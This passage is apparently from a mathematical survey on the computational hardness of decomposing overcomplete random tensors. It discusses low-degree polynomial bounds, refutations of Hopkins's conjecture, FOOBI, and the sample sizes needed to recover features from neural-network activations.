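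Clustering provides something like that side information. In *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures*, Carpentier and Verzelen (2026) consider $N$ observations in $n$ dimensions. Each is a random centre plus Gaussian noise, and the $r$ centres are equally likely. The task is to decide whether two given observations share a centre. These observations identify the target, so no centre needs a larger weight.

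Carpentier and Verzelen find that low-degree polynomials can use moments of order $q$ only if the number of centres $r$ is at most about $n^{q/2}$, where $n$ is the dimension. Beyond that, the random positions of the centres cause fluctuations larger than the signal, however many observations there are. In 4096 dimensions, third-order moments would stop being useful near 262,144 centres. They note that this condition is the analogue of Wein's threshold for tensors. Because it also appears in this problem, which has samples, noise and equal weights, it suggests that the enlarged component in Wein's proof is a convenience and not the source of the barrier.

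Wein expects the proof to extend from sign vectors to other distributions, such as Gaussian vectors, with the same threshold. The theorem gives no bound for structured directions, which a trained network may well have learned.

### An algorithm that works without noise

Bruce Hajek pointed out to Wein that, without noise, largest component recovery has a trivial solution for any number of components. Every entry of $T$ is a whole number plus $(1+\delta)$ times a sign, which is the product of three coordinates of $a_1$. With $\delta=0.3$, the part after the decimal point reveals the sign. For example, an entry of $17.3$ means that the sign is $+1$, and $16.7$ means that it is $-1$. The entry $T_{111}$ gives $a_{11}^3=a_{11}$, and the other coordinates follow in the same way.

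Low-degree polynomials cannot approximate this procedure, because the fractional part of a large number is not close to any polynomial of low degree. So the theorem is evidence about hardness only when the tensor contains some noise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of a few units per entry is enough to hide the fractional parts. At $r=262{,}144$ the entries have a standard deviation of about 512, so this noise is under one percent of their size. Wein believes that the expander-shaped polynomial still works when the noise has any standard deviation well below $n^{3/4}$, which is also 512 at $n=4096$.

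The lower bound also holds with noise. If a polynomial of degree $D$ estimated $a_{11}$ from the noisy tensor, averaging it over the noise would give a polynomial of degree at most $D$ in the exact tensor, with no larger error. Tensors estimated from activations are noisy because of sampling error, but this argument assumes independent noise, which sampling error is not.

### The constants at n = 4096

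The statement with exponents hides large constants. In its explicit form, the lower bound for third-order tensors says that

$$r\ge 513\,D^7\lambda_{\min}^{-2}\,n^{3/2}\quad\text{implies}\quad \mathrm{MMSE}_{\le D}\ge1-\frac1{\sqrt n}.$$

The most favourable case is degree $D=1$ with practically equal weights. At $n=4096$ the condition is then $r\ge513\times262{,}144$, or about $1.3\times10^8$. That is eight times $n^2$ (about $1.7\times10^7$) and roughly 48 times 2.8 million, the largest number of components for which a generic symmetric tensor determines its decomposition. For $D=8$, about $\log n$, the condition becomes $r\ge2.8\times10^{14}$. The theorem therefore rules out nothing at ranks where recovery is possible even in principle.

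Much of this comes from loose bounds in the proof. The exact calculation for degree 1 shows that linear estimators are already useless at a few thousand components. The corresponding term in the proof is $243\,n/r$, but the true value is about $1/r$. The proof's term is larger because its count of hypergraphs allows $n$ possibilities, and only one of them, the entry $T_1$, contributes.

For degree 1, the condition falls below $n^2$ only when $n$ exceeds 263,169, and for degree $\log n$, only when $n$ exceeds roughly $10^{31}$. The constant $c$ in the exponent is also small. At $r=n^{1.6}$, the factor $D^7$ limits the proof to degrees below $n^{1/70}$, which is about 1.1 when $n=4096$. Because of this factor, the proof leaves open whether polynomials of moderately high degree can succeed somewhat beyond $n^{3/2}$, as they seem to do in tensor principal component analysis.

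The positive half is just as uninformative at this size. Its proof requires

$$r\le\tfrac12\,3^{-3/2}D^{-81}\,n^{3/2},$$

with $D$ at least $3\log n$, which is 25 at $n=4096$. Since $25^{81}$ is about $10^{113}$, no number of components satisfies the condition. The proof also requires the largest component to have at least 6.8 times the weight of every other at this width, although this factor approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

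The theorem describes how the limit grows with $n$, but neither half gives a cutoff for a layer of 4096 neurons. The counting arguments on both sides compare $r$ with $n^{3/2}$, which is 262,144 at this width. The proofs do not determine the constants or the powers of $D$, so the true transition could be several times lower or higher.

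## How far low-degree failure is evidence of hardness

Wein's theorem covers only polynomials in the tensor's entries. To conclude that no fast algorithm can decompose tensors with far more than $n^{3/2}$ random components, one has to assume that polynomials do as well as any fast algorithm on problems of this kind. The theorem assumes no hardness hypothesis, so it is unaffected by the October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time), which Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The step from polynomials to all fast algorithms is the subject of a different conjecture, and two papers refuted forms of it in 2025 and 2026.

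### Hopkins's conjecture

Samuel Hopkins made this step precise for detection problems in a 2018 doctoral thesis. The data come either from a planted distribution $P$, which contains a hidden structure, or from a null distribution $Q$, which does not, and an algorithm has to decide which. A polynomial $f$ helps if its average differs between the two by much more than its typical fluctuation under $Q$. The degree-$D$ advantage is the best ratio that any polynomial of degree at most $D$ achieves:

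$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\le D}=\max_{\deg f\le D}\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_Q(f)}} .$$

Hopkins conjectured that if the advantage stays bounded as $n$ grows, for some $D\ge(\log n)^{1+c}$ with $c>0$, then no polynomial-time algorithm can detect the structure reliably. There are three conditions:

1. Under the null distribution, the entries of the data are independent and identically distributed.
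2. Relabeling the $n$ underlying variables, such as the vertices of a graph, does not change the planted distribution.
3. The algorithm has to keep working when fresh draws from the null replace a small constant fraction of the planted entries at random.

The noise condition excludes fast algorithms that depend on exact relations. Suppose we have $m$ equations of the form $x_i+x_j+x_k=b$ modulo 2 in $n$ unknown bits, and want to know whether the right-hand sides are random or agree with a hidden solution. Gaussian elimination can tell once $m$ is well above $n$, but low-degree polynomials fail until $m$ is about $n^{3/2}$. With 4096 unknowns, elimination works and low-degree polynomials fail between roughly 4096 and 262,144 equations. If a small fraction of the equations are wrong, elimination breaks down, and researchers believe the problem is hard in this range. Noise likewise breaks Hajek's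 method of reading a component off the fractional parts of a noiseless tensor.

The symmetry condition excludes a construction by Justin Holmgren and Wein. A random codeword of a suitable error-correcting code looks uniformly random on any small set of positions, so low-degree polynomials have no advantage in distinguishing it from random noise. A fast decoder can still recognize a slightly corrupted codeword by using the order of the positions.

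Wein's 2025 survey lists dozens of problems where known fast algorithms and polynomials of degree about $\log n$ stop working at the same point. One is finding a clique, a set of vertices all connected to each other, hidden in a random graph with $n$ vertices. Exhaustive search succeeds once the clique has slightly more than $2\log_2 n$ vertices, but known fast algorithms and low-degree polynomials both need about $\sqrt n$. For $n = 4096$, these sizes are 24 and 64. The list also includes community detection, tensor principal component analysis and several versions of sparse principal component analysis.

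These successes are not independent, because many of the best algorithms on the list are spectral methods, which polynomials of degree $\log n$ can usually imitate. The successes are therefore good evidence about existing techniques but weaker evidence about techniques not yet invented. Tensor decomposition is also on the list, but its entry is Wein's own theorem, so it cannot be separate support for reading that theorem as evidence of hardness.

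### Two refutations

In a stronger form of the conjecture, failure at degree $D$ implies that detection takes time about $n^D$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) constructs random graphs that meet all three conditions and on which polynomials of degree up to $n^{1-O(\varepsilon)}$ have zero advantage, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise rate. Under the stronger form, detection would take nearly exponential time, but the paper gives an algorithm that needs only $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps.

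Their graphs encode the values of polynomials over a finite field, and the algorithm uses list decoding, which finds all polynomials that agree with enough of the noisy values. Relabeling the vertices hides about $\log n$ special rows that the decoder needs, and searching for them takes $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps.

This left open the polynomial-time form, which most applications rely on. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, refuted that as well, with a test that does not have to find any special rows. The data are again a graph, with one bit for each pair of vertices. Under the null distribution all the bits are fair coin flips. To make a planted graph, with all arithmetic modulo 2:

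1. Give each vertex $i$ a string $x_i$ of $m$ bits, where $m$ is a constant multiple of $\log n$.
2. Evaluate $K$ fixed polynomials of degree at most $d$ on $x_i$, where $d\ge3$ is a constant and $K$ is of order $(\log n)^d$. The results form a vector $v_i$ of $K$ bits.
3. Draw a random symmetric $K\times K$ matrix $B$ of bits with a zero diagonal, and set the bit for the pair $(i,j)$ to $v_i^\top Bv_j$.
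4. Shuffle the vertices.

Mao chooses the strings and the polynomials so that any $L$ of the vectors $v_i$ are linearly independent, where $L$ is of order $(\log n)^{d-1}$. Any $L/2$ pairs of vertices involve at most $L$ vertices, so the vectors of those vertices are linearly independent. After a change of basis, the bits of these pairs are different entries of $B$, so they are independent coin flips. Each term of a polynomial of degree $L/2$ involves at most $L/2$ bits, so every such polynomial has exactly the same average as under the null, and the advantage is zero.

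The test picks $T$ anchor vertices, where $T$ is another constant multiple of $\log n$, and $\sqrt n$ other vertices. For each of the other vertices, it lists all products of at most $s$ of the $T$ bits that record the vertex's edges to the anchors, where $s$ is a smaller multiple of $\log n$. These lists are the columns of a matrix. If the columns are linearly dependent, the test classifies the graph as planted.

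In a planted graph, the bit between a fixed anchor and vertex $j$ is a polynomial of degree at most $d$ in the string $x_j$, so a product of $s$ such bits is a polynomial of degree at most $ds$ in the same $m$ variables. These polynomials form a space of dimension $\sum_{k\le ds}\binom mk$, which Mao keeps below $n^{1/4}$ by the choice of constants. The $\sqrt n$ columns therefore span fewer than $n^{1/4}$ dimensions and are linearly dependent. Under the null distribution, the columns come from random bits and have more than $\sqrt n$ entries each, and they are linearly independent with high probability.

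The dependence remains after noise is added. A column stays intact if none of its $T$ bits changes, which happens with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. This is a small negative power of $n$ because $T$ is proportional to $\log n$, so for small enough $\varepsilon$, more than $n^{1/4}$ columns stay intact. These columns are dependent among themselves, however the other columns change. The proof covers noise rates up to a constant below 9%, whereas the conjecture implied hardness at every positive rate. The test takes $O(n^2)$ steps, about as long as reading the graph.

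Some special cases of the conjecture have been proved. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (Hsieh, Kane and colleagues, 2026) considers strings of bits whose distribution stays the same under every reordering. If the advantage vanishes at a degree of order $\log n$, then no test can distinguish a noisy version of such a string from random bits. *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (Chen and Li, 2026) proves a similar result for subgraphs hidden in sparse random graphs, with a restriction on the subgraph's shape when the background graph is dense enough. Both theorems show that detection is impossible even with unlimited time, so they cannot apply to a problem with a statistical-computational gap, where a slow algorithm succeeds.

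### Consequences for tensor decomposition

Hopkins's conjecture never applied to random tensor decomposition, because it requires that low-degree polynomials fail at detection, and a polynomial of degree four succeeds when $r$ is well below $n^3$. *Statistical-to-computational gaps in central limit theorems for high-dimensional tensors* (De and Kunisky, 2026) proves that, for Gaussian components and with the entries with repeated indices left out, no test of any kind succeeds when $r$ is much larger than $n^3$. The conjecture would have predicted nothing for $r$ between $n^{3/2}$ and $n^2$ even if it were true, so its refutations take away no evidence of hardness in that range.

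Wein's survey reports no attempt to state the corresponding assumption for recovery as a precise conjecture, and it describes one recovery problem where the assumption fails. In that problem, a label at the root of a tree passes down to the leaves with random errors, and the task is to infer the root's label from the leaves. An efficient algorithm called belief propagation makes the best possible inference. Below a certain signal strength, low-degree polynomials fail while belief propagation still extracts information about the root's label. The polynomials' limit still has some meaning, since it coincides with the limit for a version of the task with additional noise.

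The counterexamples of Buhai and colleagues and of Mao rely on hidden codes. Independent random components have no evident structure of that kind. Mao's construction extends to symmetric tensors of any order and to data that look like independent Gaussian numbers, but in the Gaussian version the signs of the entries carry the code, and a little noise leaves most of them unchanged. A sum of thousands of real-valued rank-one terms with an error in every entry has no discrete values that an algorithm could restore by rounding. This is a reason to doubt that a similar test could find random components, but it is not a proof that none can.

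The method is closer to tensor decomposition than the code is. It multiplies entries, arranges the products in a matrix and computes the matrix's rank, as a nonlinear flattening does. Kothari and colleagues proved limits on nonlinear flattenings, but only for those whose rank grows additively with the number of components. An algorithm that used rank in some other way could still exist.

A second example from Buhai and colleagues, which may be the more relevant warning, consists of two distributions over $n\times n$ matrices with random eigenvectors and specially designed eigenvalues. The low-degree advantage vanishes up to degree about $n^{1/3}$, yet the largest eigenvalue distinguishes the two distributions, even with noise. This does not contradict Hopkins's conjecture, because the entries are not independent under the null. But the entries are also dependent in tensor decomposition, because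 the other $r-1$ components obscure the one we want, and the best algorithms for random components are spectral. Low-degree polynomials approximate spectral methods well only if the eigenvalue that carries the signal exceeds the others by a constant factor. A spectral algorithm that works without such a gap could in principle succeed beyond the low-degree limit, although nobody has found one for tensors.

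The refutations also weaken one common reading of Wein's theorem, that decomposition beyond $n^{3/2}$ takes time exponential in a power of $n$. This reading relies on a correspondence between degree and time, which Buhai and colleagues' first example shows can be wrong by a very large margin. The record of past successes best supports the more modest reading, that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Researchers still use this modest reading. For example, *Low-degree estimation thresholds in planted hypergraphs and tensor PCA*, which appeared after the first refutation, acknowledges that refutation and treats low-degree bounds as strong evidence for natural models. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* is more vulnerable to the refutations, because its route from testing to recovery assumes that low-degree polynomials correctly predict the difficulty of testing.

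Feature directions in a trained network may be structured. In Mao's example, the hidden structure made an apparently hard problem easy, so structured features could be easier to recover than random ones. They could also be harder to recover, for instance if many of them point in similar directions and this interferes with spectral algorithms. Wein's theorem does not cover either case.

### Other kinds of evidence

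Low-degree bounds are one of several ways to argue that a problem with random inputs is hard.

| Kind of evidence | What it establishes | Random order-3 tensors beyond $n^{3/2}$ components |
|---|---|---|
| Low-degree polynomials | No polynomial up to some degree succeeds | Wein's theorem, for recovery of one enlarged component |
| Sum-of-squares lower bound | Semidefinite programs up to some size cannot certify a bound | None |
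| Statistical query lower bound | Methods that use only approximate averages over samples fail | None, since a single tensor is not a list of samples |
| Reduction | A fast algorithm would also solve another problem that researchers believe is hard | None |
| Landscape analysis | Local search on one particular objective gets stuck | Partial results at order 4 only |

**Sum-of-squares.** Many theorists regard lower bounds against sum-of-squares programs as the best evidence of this type, because these programs are powerful and tolerate noise. But such lower bounds usually concern certification, which means proving that a given input lacks a certain kind of structure. Ge and Ma's sum-of-squares bound on the cubic form of a random tensor is a certificate, since their method never accepts a tensor that violates the bound. A proof that all sum-of-squares programs fail to certify such a bound above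 rank $n^{3/2}$ would not show that finding the components is hard.

Recovering a hidden structure and certifying that none exists can have different limits. In Wein's example, each vertex of a graph has $d$ neighbours, and the graph has a hidden colouring with $k$ colours in which connected vertices always differ. For large $k$, partly recovering the colouring becomes easy once $d$ exceeds $k^2$, but certifying that a random graph has no such colouring becomes easy only once $d$ exceeds $4k^2$.

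Tensor rank shows a similar separation. According to *Exact nuclear norm, completion and decomposition for random overcomplete tensors* (2020), there is no known way to certify the rank of a tensor when $r$ is much larger than $n$. Spectral algorithms nevertheless find the components of random tensors with $r$ close to $n^{3/2}$. Certification in particular may be very difficult at such ranks, because proving that some explicit tensor has rank above $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ would imply strong lower bounds on circuit size.

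A reduction converts instances of one problem into instances of another, so that a fast algorithm for the second would solve the first. The usual starting point here is the hidden clique problem. Suppose a reduction turned graphs with a hidden clique into random tensors with $r$ components, and ordinary random graphs into Gaussian noise. For any $r$ well below $n^3$, a polynomial of degree four can tell the two outputs apart, so the reduction would give a fast way to detect cliques. If hidden cliques are hard to detect, no such reduction exists. A reduction showing that tensor decomposition is hard would have to start from a problem where detection is easy and recovery is hard, or compare two tensors that both have components.

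Reductions do exist for related problems with a single hidden vector. Bresler and Harbuzova (2026), in *Average-Case Reductions for k-XOR and Tensor PCA*, study problems in which one observes $m$ products of $k$ coordinates of a hidden sign vector $x$ of length $n$. Each product has the right sign with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac\delta2$. Known fast algorithms need $m\delta^2$ to be about $n^{k/2}$. Tensor principal component analysis is essentially the extreme case where one observes nearly all $n^k$ products, each very noisy.

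Bresler and Harbuzova's basic step is to multiply two observations that share coordinates. For example, $x_1x_2x_3$ times $x_3x_4x_5$ equals $x_1x_2x_4x_5$, because $x_3^2=1$, which gives an observation of order 4 with $\delta^2$ in place of $\delta$. The difficult part is choosing the pairs so that the products have nearly the same distribution as genuine independent observations. They prove that if the version with fewer observations is hard just below its threshold for large $k$, then tensor principal component analysis is hard just below its own threshold. Their method covers detection and recovery but not certification. An earlier result shows that tensor principal component analysis is hard, assuming that cliques in random hypergraphs are hard to find. *Efficient reductions from a Gaussian source with applications to statistical-computational tradeoffs* (2025) extends that result to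 several kinds of non-Gaussian noise.

These results support the view that order-3 tensors contain information that fast algorithms cannot recover, but they all concern noise with independent entries, whereas in tensor decomposition the other components act as the noise.

**Noisy sums of rank-one terms.** Detection also becomes hard for sums of random rank-one terms when there is enough independent noise. De and Kunisky scale each rank-one term by $n^{-2/3}$ and add Gaussian noise to make up the difference. Polynomials of degree up to some power of $n$ then fail at detection once $r$ is well above $n^{1/3}$, while exhaustive search works up to about $n^{2/3}$. For $n=4096$, these limits are 16 and 256 components. With 16 components, the noise in each entry is about 1000 times as large as one component's contribution. The standard arguments from detection to recovery apply in this regime.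 The limit on $r$ is also far below $n$, so noise can matter more than the $n^{3/2}$ barrier for exact tensors.

*Statistical and Computational Limits for Cumulant Tensor Inference* (2026) describes a regime in which efficient detection is harder than efficient estimation. A lower bound for one task therefore does not establish a lower bound for the other without a separate argument.

### The equal-weight model and the search for better algorithms

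Wein's theorem applies when one component has a larger weight than the others, and the case of exactly equal weights still seems to be open. Wein suggests proving that random tensors with $r$ and $r+1$ components are hard to tell apart, which would settle the equal-weight case for low-degree polynomials. The problem would still fall outside Hopkins's conjecture, even a repaired version with the same conditions, because neither distribution has independent entries.

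As of December 2026, no published polynomial-time algorithm appears to handle random order-3 tensors with $r$ a fixed power of $n$ above $n^{3/2}$. The newest decomposition algorithm, Sivan's, makes much weaker assumptions about the components but works only up to $r = 3n/2$. Ge and Ma reached $n^{3/2}$ in 2015, and later work has made the algorithms faster without raising the exponent. An algorithm that went beyond $n^{3/2}$ would have to compute something that polynomials of degree $n^c$ cannot approximate. To be useful for activations, it would also have to tolerate an error in every entry of the tensor, which rules out most of the methods that have beaten low-degree polynomials on other problems.

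## Higher-order moments and the data they need

The limit of about $n^{3/2}$ random components applies to tensors of order 3. For tensors of order $k$, Wein's theorem gives a limit of $n^{k/2}$ for low-degree polynomials. Averages of products of four activation coordinates could therefore reveal many more features than averages of products of three, but they form larger tensors and need more data.

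### Limits by order

Write $z=x-\mu$ for the centred activation and $C$ for its covariance matrix. The fourth cumulant tensor is

$$K^{(4)}_{iklm}=\mathbb{E}[z_iz_kz_lz_m]-C_{ik}C_{lm}-C_{il}C_{km}-C_{im}C_{kl}.$$

The subtracted products are the fourth moments of a centred Gaussian vector with the same covariance. For independent coefficients the mixed terms cancel, as they do at order 3, and $K^{(4)}=\sum_j\kappa_ja_j^{\otimes4}$, where $\kappa_j$ is now the fourth cumulant of the $j$-th coefficient. A coefficient that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has $\kappa=p(1-p)\,(1-6p(1-p))$, which is close to $p$ when $p$ is small and is zero at $p\approx0.21$.

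| Order $k$ | Entries at $n=4096$ | Random components, $n^{k/2}$ | Generic components, fast algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6.9\times10^{10}$ | 262,144 | just under $2n=8192$ |
| 4 | $2.8\times10^{14}$ | 16.8 million | a constant times $n^2$ |
| 5 | $1.2\times10^{18}$ | 1.1 billion | $n^2/2=8.4$ million |
| 6 | $4.7\times10^{21}$ | 69 billion | order $n^3$ |

Generic components gain the most from the step to order 4, where the limits for generic and random components are both of order $n^2$. Kothari and colleagues conclude that generic components are then no harder than random ones, apart from the constant. Parameter counting suggests that the tensor determines more components than these limits allow, since a symmetric tensor of order 4 has enough distinct entries for about $n^3/24$ components, or 2.9 billion at $n=4096$. At every order, then, fast algorithms probably find fewer components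 than the data determine.

### Rank-one matrices in a subspace

A fourth-order tensor can be rearranged as a square matrix with $n^2$ rows, one for each pair of indices:

$$M=\sum_{j=1}^r\kappa_j\,(a_j\otimes a_j)(a_j\otimes a_j)^\top .$$

Each feature adds 1 to the rank of $M$ as long as the vectors $a_j\otimes a_j$ are linearly independent. These vectors lie in the space of symmetric $n\times n$ matrices, which has dimension $n(n+1)/2$, or about 8.4 million. A third-order tensor gives only an $n\times n^2$ matrix, whose rank is at most $n$.

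Knowing $M$ does not yet give the features, because its eigenvectors are mixtures of the $a_j\otimes a_j$. This is the rotation problem again, now in a larger space. In 2007 De Lathauwer, Castaing and Cardoso published a way around it called FOOBI, for Fourth-Order-Only Blind Identification. The textbook *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) divides it into three steps:

1. Compute the span of the vectors $a_j\otimes a_j$, which is the column space of $M$.
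2. Treat each vector in the span as an $n\times n$ matrix, and find the matrices of rank one.
3. Each of these is a multiple of some $a_ja_j^\top$. Its top eigenvector is $a_j$.

The method works because, in general, the span contains no other rank-one matrices. Take four features in three dimensions, along the three coordinate vectors and $(1,1,1)$. Every matrix in the span has the form

$$\begin{pmatrix}\alpha_1+\alpha_4&\alpha_4&\alpha_4\\ \alpha_4&\alpha_2+\alpha_4&\alpha_4\\ \alpha_4&\alpha_4&\alpha_3+\alpha_4\end{pmatrix}.$$

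If a matrix in the span, with coefficients $\alpha_i$, has rank one, all its $2\times2$ minors are zero. The minor from rows 1 and 2 and columns 1 and 3 is $(\alpha_1+\alpha_4)\alpha_4-\alpha_4^2=\alpha_1\alpha_4$. Checking the other minors shows that every product $\alpha_i\alpha_j$ with $i\neq j$ must be zero. At most one coefficient can then be nonzero, so the only rank-one matrices in the span are the four we want.

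The same argument works for larger $n$. Since each $a_ja_j^\top$ has zero minors, the minors of $\sum_j\alpha_ja_ja_j^\top$ contain only the products $\alpha_i\alpha_j$ with $i\ne j$. If enough of the minors are independent, all these products must vanish. Ma and colleagues require the vectors $a_i\otimes a_i\otimes a_j\otimes a_j-a_i\otimes a_j\otimes a_i\otimes a_j$, one for each pair of features, to be linearly independent.

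The $a_j$ are unknown, so the algorithm works with some other basis $B_1,\dots,B_r$ of the span and looks for coefficients $\beta_p$ such that $\sum_p\beta_pB_p$ has rank one. The minors of this sum are quadratic in the $\beta_p$ but linear in the products $\beta_p\beta_q$, so the algorithm treats these products as the entries of an unknown symmetric $r\times r$ matrix and solves a linear system. The solutions are exactly the matrices $\sum_jc_j\,\beta^{(j)}\beta^{(j)\top}$, where $\beta^{(j)}$ holds the coordinates of $a_ja_j^\top$ in the basis. The $\beta^{(j)}$ are $r$ linearly independent vectors in $r$ dimensions, so simultaneous diagonalization finds them.

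A symmetric $n\times n$ matrix has $n^2(n^2-1)/12$ linearly independent $2\times 2$ minors, and $r$ features have $r(r-1)/2$ pairwise products. In the example, both numbers are 6. For large $n$, they are equal near $r=n^2/\sqrt6$, which is about 6.85 million at $n=4096$.

The proven limit is lower. The original analysis claimed about $n^2/2$ components for general fourth-order tensors. Johnston, Lovitz and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Computing linear sections of varieties*, found an error in the proof and gave a correct one for $r\le(n-1)^2/4$. Dastidar, Weicht and Wein (2025), in *Improving the Threshold for Finding Rank-1 Matrices in a Subspace*, raised this to $(n-2)^2/2$, which nearly restores the original claim, and showed that the method fails beyond $n^2/\sqrt2$.

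Activation tensors are symmetric, and for symmetric tensors the guarantee from Johnston and colleagues holds for $r\le n(n-1)/6$. Dastidar and colleagues conjecture that the true limit is $n^2/\sqrt6$, the value given by counting minors. They proved this by computer for every $n$ up to 21, where the limit is 180 components. In their numerical tests up to $n=14$, recovery was nearly exact up to the limit and failed when the number of matrices exceeded it by one.

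At $n=4096$, a polynomial-time algorithm is proved to recover up to 2,795,520 features from exact fourth-order data. A generic third-order tensor determines at most 2,798,250, so even unlimited computing time would recover only slightly more features from third-order data.

FOOBI would still be far too slow. *A Robust Spectral Algorithm for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition* (2022) estimates that it takes at least about $r^3n^4$ steps, which is $5\times10^{30}$ for 262,144 features. That is several hundred million times the estimate for the third-order algorithm of Ding and colleagues. The paper's own algorithm is faster than FOOBI because it builds an auxiliary tensor of order 6, while FOOBI needs one of order 8.

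FOOBI also depends on exact ranks, which noise destroys. The sum-of-squares version by Ma and colleagues tolerates some noise for up to $n^2/10$ components, about 1.7 million here, even if the components are arbitrary vectors with small random perturbations. Their bound on the relative error of each recovered component is proportional to the size of the noise times a condition number, divided by the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of $M$. The condition number is at most polynomial in $n$, but the paper gives no explicit value. Rare features have small weights $\kappa_j$, which make the smallest eigenvalue small. If the rarest feature fires on one input in a million instead of one in a hundred, the tolerable noise falls by a factor of about 10,000.

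### Sampling error

Only about 1/24 of the entries in the fourth-order moment tensor are distinct, but these still number $1.2\times10^{13}$ and take up 47 terabytes in single precision. Power iteration avoids storing them but does not remove the sampling error.

The error is large because a single activation can look like a feature. Suppose 40 features of strength 1 are active in an activation $x$, so that $|x|^2\approx40$. In an average over $N$ activations, $x$ contributes the rank-one array $x^{\otimes4}/N$, whose size in the direction of $x$ is $|x|^4/N\approx1600/N$. A real feature that fires with probability $p$ contributes a term of size about $p$. This term is larger only if $p>1600/N$, so the feature must fire more than about 1600 times in the data. With $s$ active features and a tensor of order $k$, the required number of firings is about $s^{k/2}$. For $s=40$, that is 250 at order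 3 and 10,000 at order 5.

This rough count agrees with a theorem. Anandkumar, Ge and Janzamin (2014), in *Sample Complexity Analysis for Learning Overcomplete Latent Variable Models through Tensor Methods*, studied independent features that each fire with probability $s/r$, with randomly varying strengths when they fire. Up to logarithmic factors, the estimated fourth cumulant tensor differs from the true one by at most

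$$\frac{s^2}{N}+\sqrt{\frac{s^4}{n^3N}},$$

measured as the largest value the error takes on unit vectors. The first term is the contribution of a single activation. Comparing the sum with the weight $s/r$ of one feature gives the number of samples:

$$N\gtrsim\max\Big(sr,\ \frac{s^2r^2}{n^3}\Big).$$

For $s=40$, $r=262{,}144$ and $n=4096$, the larger quantity is $sr$, about 10 million activations. That is a modest amount of data, but the result assumes random directions and a starting vector close to each feature. Without such a start, the method of Anandkumar and colleagues needs about $r^2s$ samples and can only handle $r$ up to a constant multiple of $n$. At $r=8192$, this is about 2.7 billion samples.

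Sparsity greatly reduces the number of samples needed. If all $r$ coefficients were active on every input, the same method with a good initialization would need about $r^2$ samples up to $r=n^{3/2}$ and $r^4/n^3$ beyond that. For 262,144 features, $r^2$ is about $7\times10^{10}$.

In the dense case with $r=n$, the amount of data needed also depends on computing time. Auddy and Yuan (2023) proved in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis* that about $n$ samples are enough in principle to estimate the directions, while low-degree polynomials need about $n^2$. At $n=4096$, these are 4096 and about 17 million samples. Their polynomial-time estimator needs $n^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors.

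The usual approach looks for the direction in which the sampled data have the largest fourth cumulant. Auddy and Yuan showed that with fewer than order $n^2$ samples this fails whatever the search method, because the best direction is nearly perpendicular to every true one. The threshold is $n^2$ because a single sample, with $|x|^2\approx n$, contributes about $n^2/N$ to the fourth moment along its own direction. Another estimate needs only about $n$ samples because it limits the influence of such extreme values, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently. The failure theorem is asymptotic, and its bound on the overlap with a true direction falls like $n^{-1/8}\sqrt{\log n}$, which is still about 1 at $n=4096$.

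The number of activations needed grows in proportion to a feature's rarity. Under the rule of $s^2$ firings, a feature that fires on one input in 10,000 requires about 16 million activations, and one that fires on one in a million requires 1.6 billion. These figures extrapolate from a theorem that assumes all features fire equally often. For unequal weights, the convergence guarantee behind these results requires the error to be at most a sixth of the smallest weight, so the rarest feature determines the sample size for all of them.

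### Clustering with more groups than dimensions

Carpentier and Verzelen determined how much data low-degree polynomials need to decide whether two of $N$ noisy observations share one of $r$ random centres. The noise has variance 1 in every coordinate, and the centres have squared length about $\Delta^2$. Write $r=n^{p/2}$ with $p>2$. If $\Delta^2$ grows more slowly than any power of $n$, low-degree polynomials need about

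$$N\approx r^2\,n^{\lceil p\rceil/2}$$

observations, where $\lceil p\rceil$ is $p$ rounded up. This many is also enough when $p$ is not a whole number, up to factors smaller than any power of $n$.

The polynomials that achieve this compare the two target observations through many others, called helpers. Each polynomial links the observations in a network where every helper has $q$ links and every link has a different coordinate. For each link, it multiplies the two observations' values in that coordinate. It then multiplies these products together and sums over all choices of helpers and coordinates. If two linked observations share a centre, their product averages $\Delta^2/n$; otherwise it averages zero. The total is therefore large on average only if the two targets share a centre.

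Each helper uses $q/2$ coordinates, because two observations share every link. Its effect on the total has three parts:

- The squared signal gains a factor $N^2\Delta^{2q}/r^2$. There are $N$ possible helpers, and one in $r$ belongs to the right group.
- The variance from the Gaussian noise gains a factor $Nn^{q/2}$, the number of terms in the sum.
- The variance from the random positions of the centres gains a factor $N^2\Delta^{2q}/(r\,n^{q/2})$. It comes from helpers in other groups, whose centres have accidental correlations.

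Dividing the squared signal by each variance gives two conditions:

$$\frac{N\Delta^{2q}}{r^2n^{q/2}}\ge1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{n^{q/2}}{r}\ge1 .$$

More data or a larger separation can satisfy the condition on the left. The condition on the right contains neither $N$ nor $\Delta$ and fails when $q<p$, so no amount of data makes moments of order below $p$ usable. With $r=65{,}536$ centres in 4096 dimensions, each helper divides the ratio of squared signal to centre variance by 16 in a second-order network and multiplies it by 4 in a third-order network. The smallest usable order is therefore 3, and the condition on the left gives the required sample size.

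| Centres $r$ at $n=4096$ | $p$ | Lowest usable order | Low-degree polynomials, $r^2n^{\lceil p\rceil/2}$ | Unlimited computing, about $rn/\log r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 2.67 | 3 | $1.1\times10^{15}$ | $2.4\times10^7$ |
| $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ | 3.33 | 4 | $1.8\times10^{19}$ | $3.1\times10^8$ |

Storing $10^{15}$ activations of width 4096 in single precision would take 16 exabytes. At $r=n^{3/2}=262{,}144$, where $p$ is exactly 3, the theorems place the number of activations needed between $1.8\times10^{16}$ and $1.2\times10^{18}$, depending on whether order 3 still works at that rank.

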